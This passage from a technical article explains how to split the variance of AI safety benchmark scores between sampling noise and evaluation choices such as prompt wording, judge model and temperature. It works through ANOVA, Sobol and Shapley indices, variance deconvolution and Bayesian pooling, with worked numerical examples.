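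With either kind of target, keeping the label of every response, not only the score of each run, can make the estimate of sampling noise much more precise. Wang simulated 100 questions with five responses each and estimated the noise in two ways, from the spread of the five run scores and from the spread of the responses within each question. The variance of the first estimate was about 500 times that of the second. The second method works only if the draws for one question are independent of the draws for the others.

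### Choosing factors and their values

A choice belongs among the factors if the evaluator could have defended a different value and wants to know how it would have affected the score. A seed share, like a margin of error, reflects only the choices that varied. An analysis with a single judge can therefore produce a large seed share even if changing the judge would move the score far more than any change of seed.

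An evaluator can rarely include every factor, since five factors with four values each already make 1,024 configurations. Messing recommends running a small pilot before the main study, over the factors that vary in deployment, to find out which ones contribute most to the variance. The pilot can reveal only the effects of the prompts and judges the evaluator includes. The evaluator also cannot control some settings of hosted models.

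Most factors in a safety evaluation are nominal, meaning their values are names with no order or distance between them. There is no midpoint between judge A and judge B, and we can learn little about a third judge from results for two unless the two are a sample from a wider group. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as samples because evaluators want conclusions that hold for other wordings too. Judge models count as fixed choices because evaluators usually pick them deliberately.

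This decision also changes the variance estimate. If the prompts with rates of 10% and 20% are the only two that anyone will use, their variance is 25 in squared percentage points. If they are two wordings out of many, the evaluator has to divide the sum of squared deviations by one instead of two, which gives an estimated variance of 50. The seed share of the 200-item score then drops from 20% to 11%, although the data are the same. An estimate from two wordings is very unreliable, so an evaluator who wants to generalise to other wordings needs more than two.

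### Prompts that measure the same thing

A reworded prompt tests sensitivity to wording only if it still asks for the same thing. A system prompt that tells the model to answer every request, however dangerous, changes the task. It can be a useful factor in a study of how permission affects a model's behavior, but its effect should not be included in an estimate of how much wording matters.

Messing requires prompt variants to keep the same task or grading rubric, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or a different output format can cause errors in answer parsing or change what the benchmark measures, so such changes should be separate factors.

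*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) provides a practical procedure for varying the wording of questions while preserving their meaning. Its benchmark consists of 285 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. A language model rewrote each question under instructions to keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the options, and to add no new hazards or moral rules. Two other models then independently checked whether each rewrite had the same meaning, kept the constraints of the task, read naturally and differed substantially in wording. The researchers dropped any rewrite that failed a check with either model, without trying to repair it, which left 262 matched questions. They also read 50 of the rewrites and found no change of meaning. Across four models, the accepted rewrites produced no statistically reliable shift in behaviour. However, such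 strict filtering may remove some of the rewrites that change the wording most, so a finding of a small effect applies only to the range of wordings that passed.

Repeating the same prompt can give a different response, so different responses to two wordings do not by themselves show an effect of wording. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) resamples the original prompt to measure how often the safety label changes, and counts only changes beyond that rate as effects of wording.

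The judge's instructions should also be tested in several wordings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions to one judge model, grouped by style (structure and framing). The harmful-response rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Versions in the same style, which differed only in phrasing, gave rates up to 20.1 percentage points apart. If each style had been tested with only one wording, much of this variation would have looked like an effect of style.

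### How wide a range to use

A factor's share of the score's variance grows with the range of values the evaluator gives it. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) shows that when factors are independent and act linearly, each one contributes its squared slope times its own variance, so doubling the width of a factor's range quadruples its contribution.

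Suppose a model's harmful-response rate rises in a straight line from 10% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1, and temperature is the only factor. If the evaluator draws temperatures evenly from the whole range, temperature contributes a variance of 8.3 squared percentage points. The noise of a 200-item run adds 6.3, so temperature accounts for 57% of the total variance. If the evaluator draws only from 0.4 to 0.6, temperature contributes 0.33, or 5% of the total. The seed share rises from 43% to 95%, even though the model is no more random.

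The range of each factor should depend on the question being asked. To find out whether another laboratory would get the same score, the evaluator should use the values that careful laboratories choose. To predict behaviour in a product, the evaluator should use the values that users will encounter, weighted by how often they occur. Extreme values show how far a score can move, but the resulting shares of variance do not describe ordinary use.

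The choice of items can change the shares in the same way. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, selected essays in balanced groups based on human graders' scores. It warns that an unbalanced selection would probably have increased the variance between essays and reduced the judges' share. A published share is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the values behind it and their weights.

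### Temperature as a factor or a condition

Temperature differs from most other factors because it directly controls how random the draws are. Messing compares it to a dose. Researchers choose a dose on purpose and report the result at that dose, rather than treating it as a random sample of possible doses.

Fixing the temperature is usually better for a safety evaluation. If a product runs at one temperature, the evaluator should use that temperature and report the seed share there. If temperature is a factor instead, the numerator of the seed share averages the noise over all the temperatures tested. An equal mix of greedy decoding and temperature 1 would have about half the noise of temperature 1, which does not match the noise at either setting. Making temperature a factor is reasonable if users can change it, or if the aim is to explain why laboratories with different settings report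 different scores. Even then, the evaluator should also report the noise at each temperature.

Judges also have a temperature setting. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, running the judges at a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated gradings, depending on the judge. But the average severity of all 11 judges tested at both 0 and 0.7 changed by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale between the two temperatures.

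Lowering the temperature to remove noise is a mistake unless the lower temperature is itself of interest. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The prediction variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the data variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays the same. The average score can also change. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, accuracy rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero.

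Wang found a similar trade-off in experiments on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Comparisons between pairs of models had mostly data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and mostly prediction noise at 0.8, with a similar total at both. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may be different for harmful responses.

### Factors that cannot vary independently

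Some dependence between factors is only habit. If nobody has used judge B with the plain prompt, the evaluator can simply run that combination. Other combinations are impossible. Consider a hosted model that accepts a custom temperature only when its reasoning mode is off, and suppose the evaluator uses the three available configurations equally often. These are the harmful-response rates, with sampling noise left out:

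| | Default temperature | Custom temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 10% | 13% |
| Reasoning on | 4% | Not available |

The mean is 9% and the variance is 14. Knowing only the reasoning mode explains 12.5 of the variance, and knowing only the temperature setting explains 8. The first-order indices are therefore 0.89 and 0.57, which add up to more than one. They overlap because a custom temperature is possible only when reasoning is off. The total indices are 0.43 and 0.11, both smaller than the first-order indices, which could not happen with independent factors. Owen and Prieur point out that missing combinations also disrupt the usual way of estimating Sobol indices, which holds some factors fixed while changing others. Here, the temperature setting cannot be changed while reasoning is on.

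Shapley effects can still divide up the variance here. The analyst adds the factors one at a time, notes how much more variance each one explains, and averages over all possible orders. Reasoning mode explains 12.5 if added first and 6 if added after temperature, for an average of 9.25, or 66% of the variance. Temperature explains 8 if added first and 1.5 if added second, for an average of 4.75, or 34%. As Iooss and Prieur (2017) explain in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, these effects are never negative and always add up to one.

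If the factors are independent, each factor's Shapley effect equals its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In the earlier table of two prompts and two judges, this gives 38/49 for the prompt and 11/49 for the judge. Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020) conclude in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* that Shapley effects are needed only if the factors are dependent or the gap between first-order and total indices is large.

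The seed should be left out of this division. In the Ishigami test, the hidden input X3, which stood in for the seed, had a share of 0.244, all of it from an interaction with X1. Plischke and colleagues report its Shapley effect as 0.122, since Shapley effects split the interaction equally between X1 and X3. An evaluator who wants to know how much variance would remain after fixing every factor needs the larger number. The evaluator can get it by computing the seed share with the whole configuration as one block, and can then use Shapley effects to divide the rest of the variance among the factors.

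Shapley effects can also assign a share of the variance to a factor that has no effect on the output. Iooss and Prieur take an output that equals X1 and add a second input, X2, that has no influence on it. If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, X2 still receives 32% of the variance. In an evaluation, a parser change that didn't affect scores but usually came with a new judge would likewise receive part of the judge's share. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposes a different division that gives no share to inputs that don't influence the output, even if they are correlated with inputs that do.

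The main drawback of Shapley effects is the number of runs they need, because they require the variance explained by every subset of the factors. Plischke and colleagues reduced the work for k factors from k! × k blocks of runs to 2^k, or from 4,320 blocks to 64 for six factors. But each block in their Ishigami test had 1,024 runs, so the same design with six factors would need about 65,000. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) describes an estimator that needs only k + 1 runs per sample point, or about 7,000 runs for 1,024 points, but the analyst must be able to draw values for some factors given the values of the others. In a study of ultrasonic weld inspection with 11 inputs, Iooss and Prieur instead ran the simulation 500 times, fitted a Gaussian process to the results and evaluated the fitted model 300,000 times.

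A safety evaluation with a few nominal factors can often avoid these drawbacks. If the evaluator can run every permitted configuration, the arithmetic above gives the Shapley effects from the table of average scores. The only extra runs needed are the repeats that make those averages precise. Merging the dependent factors may be even simpler. Reasoning mode and temperature can become one factor with three values, which can then vary independently of the prompt and the judge. Ordinary Sobol indices then work again, although the evaluator can no longer separate the shares of the two settings.

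## Designing the runs and estimating the shares

After choosing the score, the factors and their probabilities, the evaluator decides which configurations to run and how often to run each. With a few nominal factors, the evaluator can run every combination. With many factors, there are too many combinations to run, so the evaluator has to draw some at random. In both cases, the evaluator has to run at least some configurations more than once to measure the sampling noise.

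### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator draws 12 configurations at random, using the probabilities chosen for each factor, and runs the benchmark four times in each, with a new seed each time. This design is enough to estimate the seed share, but it doesn't show which factor matters most. The scores are percentages, so the variances are in squared percentage points.

The spread between runs of the same configuration is used to estimate the sampling noise. The evaluator takes each run's distance from the average of its own configuration, squares it, and adds up all 48 squares. Suppose the sum is 144. The evaluator divides it by 36 rather than 48, because the 12 averages come from the same runs. The result, 4, is the within-configuration mean square. It estimates E[v(X)], the variance between runs of the same configuration, averaged over configurations.

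The evaluator then computes the variance of the 12 averages. Suppose their squared distances from the overall mean add up to 55. Dividing by 11 gives a variance of 5. In analysis of variance, the standard method for data like these, the evaluator multiplies this variance by the number of runs per configuration, here 4, to get the between-configuration mean square of 20. If the configuration had no effect, the two mean squares would be about equal.

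| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between configurations | 220 | 11 | 20 | Noise variance + 4 × configuration variance |
| Within configurations | 144 | 36 | 4 | Noise variance |

The variance of 5 among the averages overstates the effect of the configuration, because each average still contains some noise. Averaging four runs cuts the noise variance from 4 to 4/4 = 1. Subtracting this from 5 leaves 4 for the configuration. A single run's score therefore has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, half from the configuration and half from the seed.

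Suppose the evaluator had run each configuration only once. The 12 scores would have a variance of about 8, and the evaluator could not tell from them that half of it is noise. An evaluator who attributed all of this variance to configuration would overestimate the variance due to configuration by a factor of two.

### How precise the shares are

An estimate from 12 configurations is rough. The calculation of a confidence interval starts from the ratio of the two mean squares, R = 20/4 = 5. With K runs per configuration,

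configuration share = (R − 1) / (R + K − 1)

which is 4/8 here. If the configuration effects and the noise are both normally distributed, the F distribution describes how far chance can move such a ratio. For 11 and 36 degrees of freedom, the 95% limits for R are 5/2.38 = 2.1 and 5 × 3.08 = 15.4. Putting these into the formula gives a configuration share between 0.22 and 0.78. The seed share has the same interval, so the data can't even show which of the two is larger.

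More runs narrow the interval mainly when they cover new configurations. Suppose the evaluator does 480 runs instead of 48, and the estimated variances stay the same. Running the same 12 configurations 40 times each would give an interval of about 0.33 to 0.75, while running 120 configurations four times each would give 0.41 to 0.59. Extra repeats make the noise estimate very precise, but 12 configurations still provide only 11 degrees of freedom for estimating the variance between configurations. Estimating the noise from individual labels, as Wang recommends, does not increase that number either.

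The subtraction can also produce a negative estimate, even though a true variance can't be negative, because both mean squares are uncertain. If the between-configuration mean square had been 3 instead of 20, the estimated variance for the configuration would have been (3 − 4)/4 = −0.25. If the configuration had no effect, this design would give a negative estimate slightly more than half the time.

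For a single benchmark, an evaluator can report a negative estimate as zero, along with the upper end of its interval. When averaging over many benchmarks, it is better to keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros makes the average too high. A strongly negative estimate may mean that something is wrong with the repeats. For example, the evaluator might have run every configuration once on Monday and again on Friday, and the provider might have updated the model in between. The update would inflate the variance within configurations but not between them.

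### Crossed designs and mixed models

To find out which factors are responsible for the configuration's share, the evaluator can use a crossed design, which includes every combination of factor values. Six prompt wordings and two judges make 12 configurations, or 48 runs at four runs each. Both judges score outputs from every wording, so a difference between their averages cannot come from one judge having had the more permissive wordings. The evaluator should run these in random order, so that a change in a hosted model halfway through does not coincide with a change of judge.

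Analysis of variance then splits the 11 degrees of freedom between configurations into five for the wording, one for the judge and five for their interaction. Each part has its own mean square, which includes some noise. The estimate for wording therefore uses only six wordings, however many times the evaluator runs each one.

In the earlier table of two prompts and two judges, the true variances were 36 for the prompt, 9 for the judge and 4 for the interaction, and the average noise variance of a run was 7.7. With K runs in each of the four configurations, noise adds an average of 7.7/(4K) to each of the three raw variances. With one run each, that is 1.9, so the interaction appears to be 5.9 on average instead of 4. The evaluator needs repeated runs to tell how much of the 5.9 is real, because repeats make it possible to estimate the 7.7 directly and subtract the right amount from each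 raw variance.

If the judges are deliberate choices but the wordings are a sample of many possible ones, the appropriate analysis is a mixed model:

score = overall mean + judge effect + wording effect + wording-judge interaction + noise

The model estimates a fixed difference between the two judges, and variances for the wordings, the interaction between judge and wording, and the noise. The difference is then uncertain partly because it varies from wording to wording, and more repeats of the same six wordings cannot remove that part of the uncertainty.

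Software usually fits mixed models by restricted maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the variances that would make the observed scores most probable, but it treats the estimated means as the true ones. This makes the variances too small, just as dividing by n instead of n − 1 does. In the 12-configuration example, the configuration variance would be 3.58 instead of 4. Restricted maximum likelihood avoids this by first reducing the scores to differences that do not depend on the overall mean or on any fixed effect such as the judge, then choosing the variances that make those differences most probable.

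Restricted maximum likelihood gives the same answer as analysis of variance when every configuration has the same number of runs and no estimate is negative. It is more useful when crashed runs or extra repeats leave some configurations with more runs than others, because the subtraction used in analysis of variance then has no single obvious form. Most programs return zero instead of a negative variance.

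### Saltelli's scheme with noisy scores

A crossed design quickly becomes too large, and it doesn't suit continuous factors such as temperature, which have endless possible values. For these cases, analysts of computer simulations often use a scheme associated with the statistician Andrea Saltelli. Clements, Geraci and colleagues (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Monte Carlo Radiation Transport*, describe its use with simulations that contain noise. There are several versions, and one common form has these steps:

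1. Draw two separate lists, A and B, of N random configurations each.
2. For each of the p factors, make a copy of list A in which only that factor's values come from list B.
3. Run the benchmark once for every configuration on all p + 2 lists, which takes N(p + 2) runs.
4. Compare the scores in matching rows of different lists.

To estimate the judge's total index, for example, the analyst compares list A with the judge's list, where matching rows have the same prompt, temperature and parser but different judges. Half the squared difference between their scores, averaged over all N rows, estimates the variance that comes from changing the judge alone. Dividing this by the total variance gives the total index. For the first-order index, the analyst compares the judge's list with list B, where matching rows have only the judge in common. If the judge matters, the two scores tend to be high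 or low together. Their covariance is the numerator of the first-order index.

The scheme needs many runs. Mohammadi and colleagues demonstrate it with N = 5,000 on a formula with four inputs, which means computing the formula 30,000 times. That is easy for a formula, but 30,000 runs of a 200-item benchmark would require six million model responses. Even with N = 100, an evaluator studying five factors would need 700 runs.

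The scheme was also designed for models without noise. Suppose every run has a fresh seed, and let m and m′ be the long-run average scores of two configurations that differ only in factor i. The scores are then m + e and m′ + e′, where e and e′ are independent noise with an average of zero. The cross terms average to zero, so half the squared difference averages to

½ E[(m − m′)²] + E[v(X)]

The first term is the factor's real effect, and the second is the full noise variance. If the factor has no effect, m equals m′ and only the noise is left, so the factor gets a total index equal to the seed share. The estimator effectively measures the total index of the factor and the seed taken together, because both changed between the two runs.

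Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example of two prompts and two judges adds an answer parser that has no effect on the score. The table shows the results the scheme would give with one run per configuration and a very large N, before and after removing the noise.

| Factor | First-order, raw | First-order, noise removed | Total, raw | Total, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
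| Judge | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Parser (no effect) | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

An evaluator who relied on the raw total indices would conclude that the parser matters nearly as much as the judge's first-order effect and can't safely be held fixed. The raw first-order indices are correct if the seed counts as an input. Their numerators need no correction because they come from multiplying two scores with independent noise, which averages out. Clements (2024) explains in *Uncertainty Quantification and Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Monte Carlo Radiation Transport* that the extra noise terms appear where the formula squares a score.

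Software may not make this correction. The R package *Sobol4R* includes code that applies the usual estimators to single noisy runs, and separate code for averages of repeated runs. Averaging reduces the error in the total indices but does not eliminate it.

### Variance deconvolution

The traditional remedy is to average so many repeats that the noise becomes negligible. Clements, Geraci and colleagues (2024), in *A variance deconvolution estimator for efficient uncertainty quantification*, propose instead to measure the noise with a few repeats and subtract it. They work on radiation transport, where a simulation follows random particles through a material, and each particle acts as one repeat. The method has four steps:

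1. Draw N configurations at random and run each K times, with K at least 2.
2. Compute the variance of the N configuration averages.
3. Compute the variance between runs within each configuration, average these N variances and divide by K.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2.

With 12 configurations and four runs each, this is the calculation 5 − 4/4 = 4 from the worked example. When every configuration has the same number of runs, variance deconvolution uses the same arithmetic as a simple analysis of variance. Clements and colleagues also study in detail how accurate the method is for noisy simulations.

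They also prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would equal the true value on average over many repetitions of the whole study. The variance of the N averages, with N − 1 as the divisor, is an unbiased estimate of their true variance, which is Var(m(X)) + E[v(X)]/K by the law of total variance. The variance between the K runs of a configuration, with K − 1 as the divisor, is an unbiased estimate of v(X) for that configuration. Its average over configurations, divided by K, is therefore an unbiased estimate of E[v(X)]/K. Because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, subtracting the second estimate from the first gives an unbiased estimate of Var(m(X)). The proof requires independent runs but not normally distributed scores.

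The same subtraction corrects Saltelli's scheme. The evaluator subtracts the average noise variance, divided by K, from both the numerator and the denominator of each total index, but only from the denominator of each first-order index. The corrected index describes a factor's effect on the long-run average score and excludes any interaction between the factor and the seed. Because it is a ratio of two estimates, it has some bias in a small study, but the bias disappears as N grows. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics* (2013) had already proposed unbiased estimators for noisy simulations of chemical reactions.

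Removing the bias can make the estimate more variable. Clements tested the corrected indices on the Ishigami function with strong added noise, using 1,000 samples and 200 repetitions of each test. The corrected indices were generally closer to the true values on average but varied more from one repetition of the test to the next, especially with few repeats. For first-order indices whose true values were near zero, the uncorrected version sometimes had the smaller overall error, because dividing by an inflated variance pulls an index towards zero. In a second test, on particles passing through nuclear fuel and water, the correction improved the total indices throughout.

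The largest reported reduction in computation comes from a model of a small nuclear reactor core. Clements varied the radius and density of four types of fuel and studied the multiplication factor, which describes whether a chain reaction grows or dies out. The traditional method and variance deconvolution both used 100 random settings of these eight inputs. The traditional method followed 500 million particles and gave a standard deviation due to the inputs of 0.00209. Variance deconvolution gave 0.00208 with 10 million particles, a 50-fold reduction in computation.

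But noise made up only about 5% of the variance in the simulations with fewer particles. Without any correction, they would have given 0.00214, just 2% above the result from the simulations with more particles. Most of the reduction in computation therefore came from following fewer particles, and subtracting the noise removed a small remaining error. An evaluator should not expect to need 50 times fewer runs in a safety evaluation, where noise can be half of the variance.

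The correction mattered more for the total indices in the same study. It lowered the total index of the least important input, the density of one fuel, from 0.11 to 0.06, which was probably still too high. The eight first-order indices added up to 0.996, which suggests almost no interactions, so the total indices should also have added up to about one. They added up to 1.74 before the correction and 1.37 after it. Clements suspects that the simulation's noise estimate was too low because successive cycles within a run were correlated. Repeats of a safety evaluation would cause the same problem if they were not independent.

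### More configurations or more repeats

With a fixed number of runs, each repeat means one fewer new configuration. Clements and colleagues prove that one run per configuration is best if the aim is only to estimate the average score over all configurations. In the worked example, the standard error of the average score would be 0.41 points with one run in each of 48 configurations, but is 0.65 points with four runs in each of 12.

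Separating noise from configuration effects by subtraction needs at least two runs per configuration, and the best number depends on how strong the noise is. Let ρ be the noise variance of a single run divided by the configuration variance. For normally distributed scores, many configurations and a fixed total number of runs, the variance of the estimated configuration variance is proportional to

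K + 2ρ + ρ²/(K − 1)

As K increases, the first term grows because there are fewer configurations, and the last term shrinks because the noise estimate improves. The sum is smallest at K = 1 + ρ, so two runs per configuration are best when noise and configuration contribute equally, as in the worked example, and ten are best when the noise variance is nine times the configuration variance.

The experiments by Clements and colleagues fit this pattern, although their noise was not normal. In their first problem, particles either passed through a slab or did not, and the noise variance of a single particle was about 13 times the variance from the inputs. The formula suggests 14 particles per setting. In simulations, about 10 particles per setting gave the most precise estimate for the share of particles that passed through, and about 20 did for the share that bounced back in a related problem.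 Two particles per setting also gave the correct answer on average, but in one test the variance of the estimate was 2.8 times as high as with 10.

The exact number of runs per configuration matters less when the aim is to estimate the seed share itself. With 48 runs in total and equal contributions from noise and configuration, the 95% interval for that share is about 0.57 wide for 12 configurations with four runs each, 0.56 for 16 with three, and 0.61 for 24 with two. An evaluator who does not yet know ρ can therefore start with two to four runs per configuration.

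Marrel and colleagues instead recommend spreading all runs over the range of inputs. They cite earlier work which found that repeating runs at the same inputs is inefficient in joint modelling, which fits one model to the mean and another to the noise. Their advice makes sense for numerical inputs that affect the score smoothly. Suppose an evaluator runs a benchmark once at a temperature of 0.50 and once at 0.51. The long-run averages at these temperatures are almost identical, so nearly all of the difference between the two scores is noise. The two runs work as a repeat and also provide information about two different temperatures.

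Another approach is to average the repeats and treat the averages as the output of a noise-free model, which leaves the bias described earlier. For this approach, *A tradeoff between explorations and repetitions* finds the division of runs that minimises a bound on errors in ranking the inputs. It also defines a second index that avoids the bias with a fixed number of repeats. Kouye and Mazo point out that the best division is well known for simple nested averages but less clear for quantities calculated from them, such as Sobol indices.

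These recommendations differ because they apply to different estimators. A smooth fitted model can estimate noise from neighbouring runs, so it needs few or no repeats. Plain averages need many repeats because some noise remains after averaging. Variance deconvolution subtracts that remaining noise, so it needs only a few repeats.

The case for repeats is much stronger when factors are nominal, as most are in a safety evaluation, because two judges can't be close to each other in the way that 0.50 is close to 0.51. Suppose the evaluator runs 48 randomly drawn configurations once each and finds a variance of 8. The configurations could have very different long-run averages and no noise, or identical averages and a noise variance of 8. Without assumptions about how configurations differ, both explanations fit the 48 scores equally well. Running a few configurations twice would quickly distinguish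 them, since the paired scores would be identical if there were no noise.

An evaluator can try to avoid repeating runs by assuming that the factors' effects add up. All runs with judge A then help to estimate one judge effect, and any variance that the added effects don't explain counts as noise, including variance from real interactions. In the prompt-and-judge example, the interaction's variance of 4 would be added to the noise variance of 7.7, and the seed share would rise from 14% to 21%. The polynomial in the Ishigami test produced the same kind of error.

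The evaluator can combine repeated runs with curve fitting when some factors are categorical, such as judge and prompt, and others are numerical, such as temperature. For each combination of judge and prompt, the evaluator can fit a smooth curve to the scores across temperatures, and repeat runs at a few of those temperatures to check that the curve fit does not count real effects as noise.

### Small samples and yes-or-no labels

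The confidence interval in the worked example assumes normal scores, which is reasonable when each score averages many responses. The assumption works badly when failures are rare or benchmarks are short. If a configuration produces no harmful response in 20 attempts, the formula p(1 − p) gives a noise variance of zero, as if the configuration could never fail. Yet a configuration with a true harmful-response rate of 5% would produce no harmful response in 20 attempts 36% of the time.

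Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, propose hierarchical Bayesian models for such data. HiBayES is a statistical framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute. It can analyse individual pass-or-fail results without averaging them first. A version for the present problem would treat each label as a weighted coin flip with probability p of a harmful response, where

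logit(p) = overall level + configuration effect + item effect

The configuration effects come from a shared normal distribution, whose width the evaluator estimates from all configurations together. The item effects have their own distribution. A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior for each unknown quantity, which describes how plausible each value is before the evaluator sees the data. The software then draws many sets of values that are plausible given the priors and the data.

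With a shared distribution, the estimate for each configuration also draws on data from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. The model would estimate a rate above zero for the configuration with no failures in 20 attempts, because similar configurations did fail. Luettgau and colleagues argue that partial pooling keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, while a common rule of thumb for conventional tests is at least 20 to 30 in each group. Needing less data matters for tests of AI agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

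The model has no separate parameter for sampling noise, because the probability p already determines the noise of a yes-or-no label. To get the seed share, the evaluator takes one plausible set of parameter values, computes each configuration's harmful-response rate p and noise variance p(1 − p), and applies the law of total variance. Repeating this for every plausible set gives a range of seed shares. The variances cannot be negative, and the range does not depend on the scores being normally distributed.

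With only a few configurations, however, the priors can strongly influence the result. An evaluator should repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and report how much the seed share changes. Partial pooling also pulls unusual configurations towards the average. A prompt that really causes many harmful responses will look less dangerous in the pooled estimate than in its raw score until there is enough data on it, so the evaluator should report the raw counts next to the pooled estimates.

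Repeated responses to each item are still necessary with a Bayesian model. With only one response per item in each configuration, an item that always fails under one configuration looks the same as an item that failed by chance, and a model without an item-by-configuration interaction treats both as noise.

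## Reusing seeds to split the seed's share

Repeated runs with fresh seeds are enough to estimate the seed share, but that share combines two kinds of effect. A seed may raise the harmful-response rate in every configuration, or it may raise the rate under one system prompt and lower it under another. The effect common to all configurations is the seed's main effect. Its first-order index is Var(E[Y | seed])/Var(Y), where E[Y | seed] is the average score over all configurations run with that seed. The rest of the seed share comes from interactions between the seed and the factors. To separate the two, the evaluator has to run different configurations with the same seed, a technique called common random numbers.

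The split matters most for comparisons, because subtracting one score from another with the same seed cancels the seed's main effect. *Bayesian Optimization Allowing for Common Random Numbers* (Pearce, Poloczek and Branke, 2019) divides a seed's effect into a constant offset, a part that changes smoothly with the inputs, and a remainder without a pattern. In one of its test problems, the analyst chooses where to station ambulances, and the seed sets when and where patients appear. A seed that puts many patients in remote places would lengthen the average journey for almost any choice of stations. If a seed's effect were only a constant offset, one seed would be enough to find the best stations.

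### Why repeats cannot separate the two

Marrel and colleagues prove this with two small models, in which X1 is a factor, X2 is the seed, and both are independent with a mean of zero and a variance of one:

Y = X2 · X1 and Y = X2 · |X1|

At any fixed X1, both models have a mean of zero and a variance of X1² across seeds, so an evaluator couldn't distinguish them by measuring the mean and variance in every configuration, even with unlimited repeats. The seed share is 100% in both. But for a fixed seed, the average over X1 is zero in the first model and X2 · E|X1| in the second. The seed's main effect is therefore zero in the first model and (E|X1|)² in the second, which is 64% of the total variance if X1 is normally distributed. If X2 is also normal, the two models have the same full distribution of outputs in every configuration, so no other summary of the repeats would distinguish them.

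*Exploiting deterministic algorithms to perform global sensitivity analysis* (Kouye, Mazo and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example. Let X be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let Z be standard normal noise. The models Y = XZ and Y = X²Z have the same output distribution, but the main effect of Z accounts for 0% of the variance in the first and 100% in the second.

This example also shows that a factor can interact with the seed without affecting the noise variance. In Y = XZ, the noise variance is 1 at both values of X, yet all the variance comes from the interaction. This contradicts Marrel and colleagues' suggestion that a factor has no interaction with the seed if it does not affect the noise variance. However, a noise variance that changes with a factor does prove that some interaction exists, because a seed effect that only added to the score would cause the same spread in every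 configuration. Two prompts with harmful-response rates of 10% and 20% have different noise variances, so at least part of their seed share must be interaction.

### Crossing seeds with configurations

An evaluator who can set the seed can treat it as one more factor in a crossed design. If all 12 configurations in the earlier example use the same four seeds for their four runs, the sum of squares within configurations, 144, splits into a part for differences between the seeds' averages and a remainder.

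| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 220 | 11 | 20 | Interaction + 4 × configuration variance |
| Seed | 78 | 3 | 26 | Interaction + 12 × seed main effect |
| Remainder | 66 | 33 | 2 | Interaction |

With these numbers, the interaction has a variance of 2, and the seed's main effect has a variance of (26 − 2)/12 = 2. The configuration variance is (20 − 2)/4 = 4.5. The earlier calculation gave 4 because it subtracted the full noise variance of 4. That was correct for fresh seeds, but with shared seeds the seed's main effect shifts all 12 averages equally and adds nothing to the spread between them. An evaluator who reuses seeds and subtracts the full noise variance will underestimate the configuration variance.

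Four seeds are far too few to measure the seed's main effect. With three degrees of freedom and normally distributed effects, the 95% interval for the variance of that effect runs from about 0.5 to 30. Keeping the individual labels also helps here, because matching responses item by item gives many more pairs with a shared seed than matching whole runs does.

### A separate stream for each source of noise

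A single seed usually controls several sources of randomness. *Variance decomposition in stochastic simulators* (Le Maître, Knio and Moraes, 2015) examines which reactions in a chemical system cause most of the variation between simulations. The standard simulator, Gillespie's algorithm, was unsuitable for this because it doesn't assign any part of the randomness to a single reaction. It draws a random waiting time until the next reaction of any kind, then makes another draw to choose which reaction occurs.

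They rebuilt the simulator so that each reaction had its own Poisson process, a random sequence of events with a constant average rate. Each process runs on its own clock, which speeds up when the current mix of molecules makes that reaction more likely. The molecule counts then depend only on these separate processes, each of which has its own seed. This makes every reaction an ordinary input with its own Sobol indices. Slides by Le Maître and Knio, in *Variance-based SA*, set out the procedure:

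1. Draw two independent sets of seeds, with one seed per reaction in each set.
2. Run the simulation with the first set.
3. For each reaction, run it again with that reaction's seed from the first set and all other seeds from the second. The covariance with the original run gives the first-order index.
4. For each reaction, run it once more with only that reaction's seed changed. This gives the total index.

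In a one-species model where molecules appear at a constant rate and disappear in proportion to their number, nearly all the early variance came from appearances. Disappearances became important as the population grew, followed by interactions between the two, because the number of molecules that can disappear depends on how many have appeared. In a three-reaction enzyme model, the reaction that splits the enzyme from its target without making a product caused almost no variance at its original rate, but had a visible effect at ten times that rate. A source of noise that is negligible under one setting may therefore matter under another. A follow-up study, *Global sensitivity analysis in stochastic simulators of uncertain reaction networks*, added uncertain reaction rates, and their interactions with each source of noise, to the same decomposition.

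A safety evaluation could similarly use one random stream for the tested model's tokens, one for the judge's tokens and, for agents, one for the environment, such as a simulated user or random tool failures. An evaluator could then change only the judge's seed and count the labels that change.

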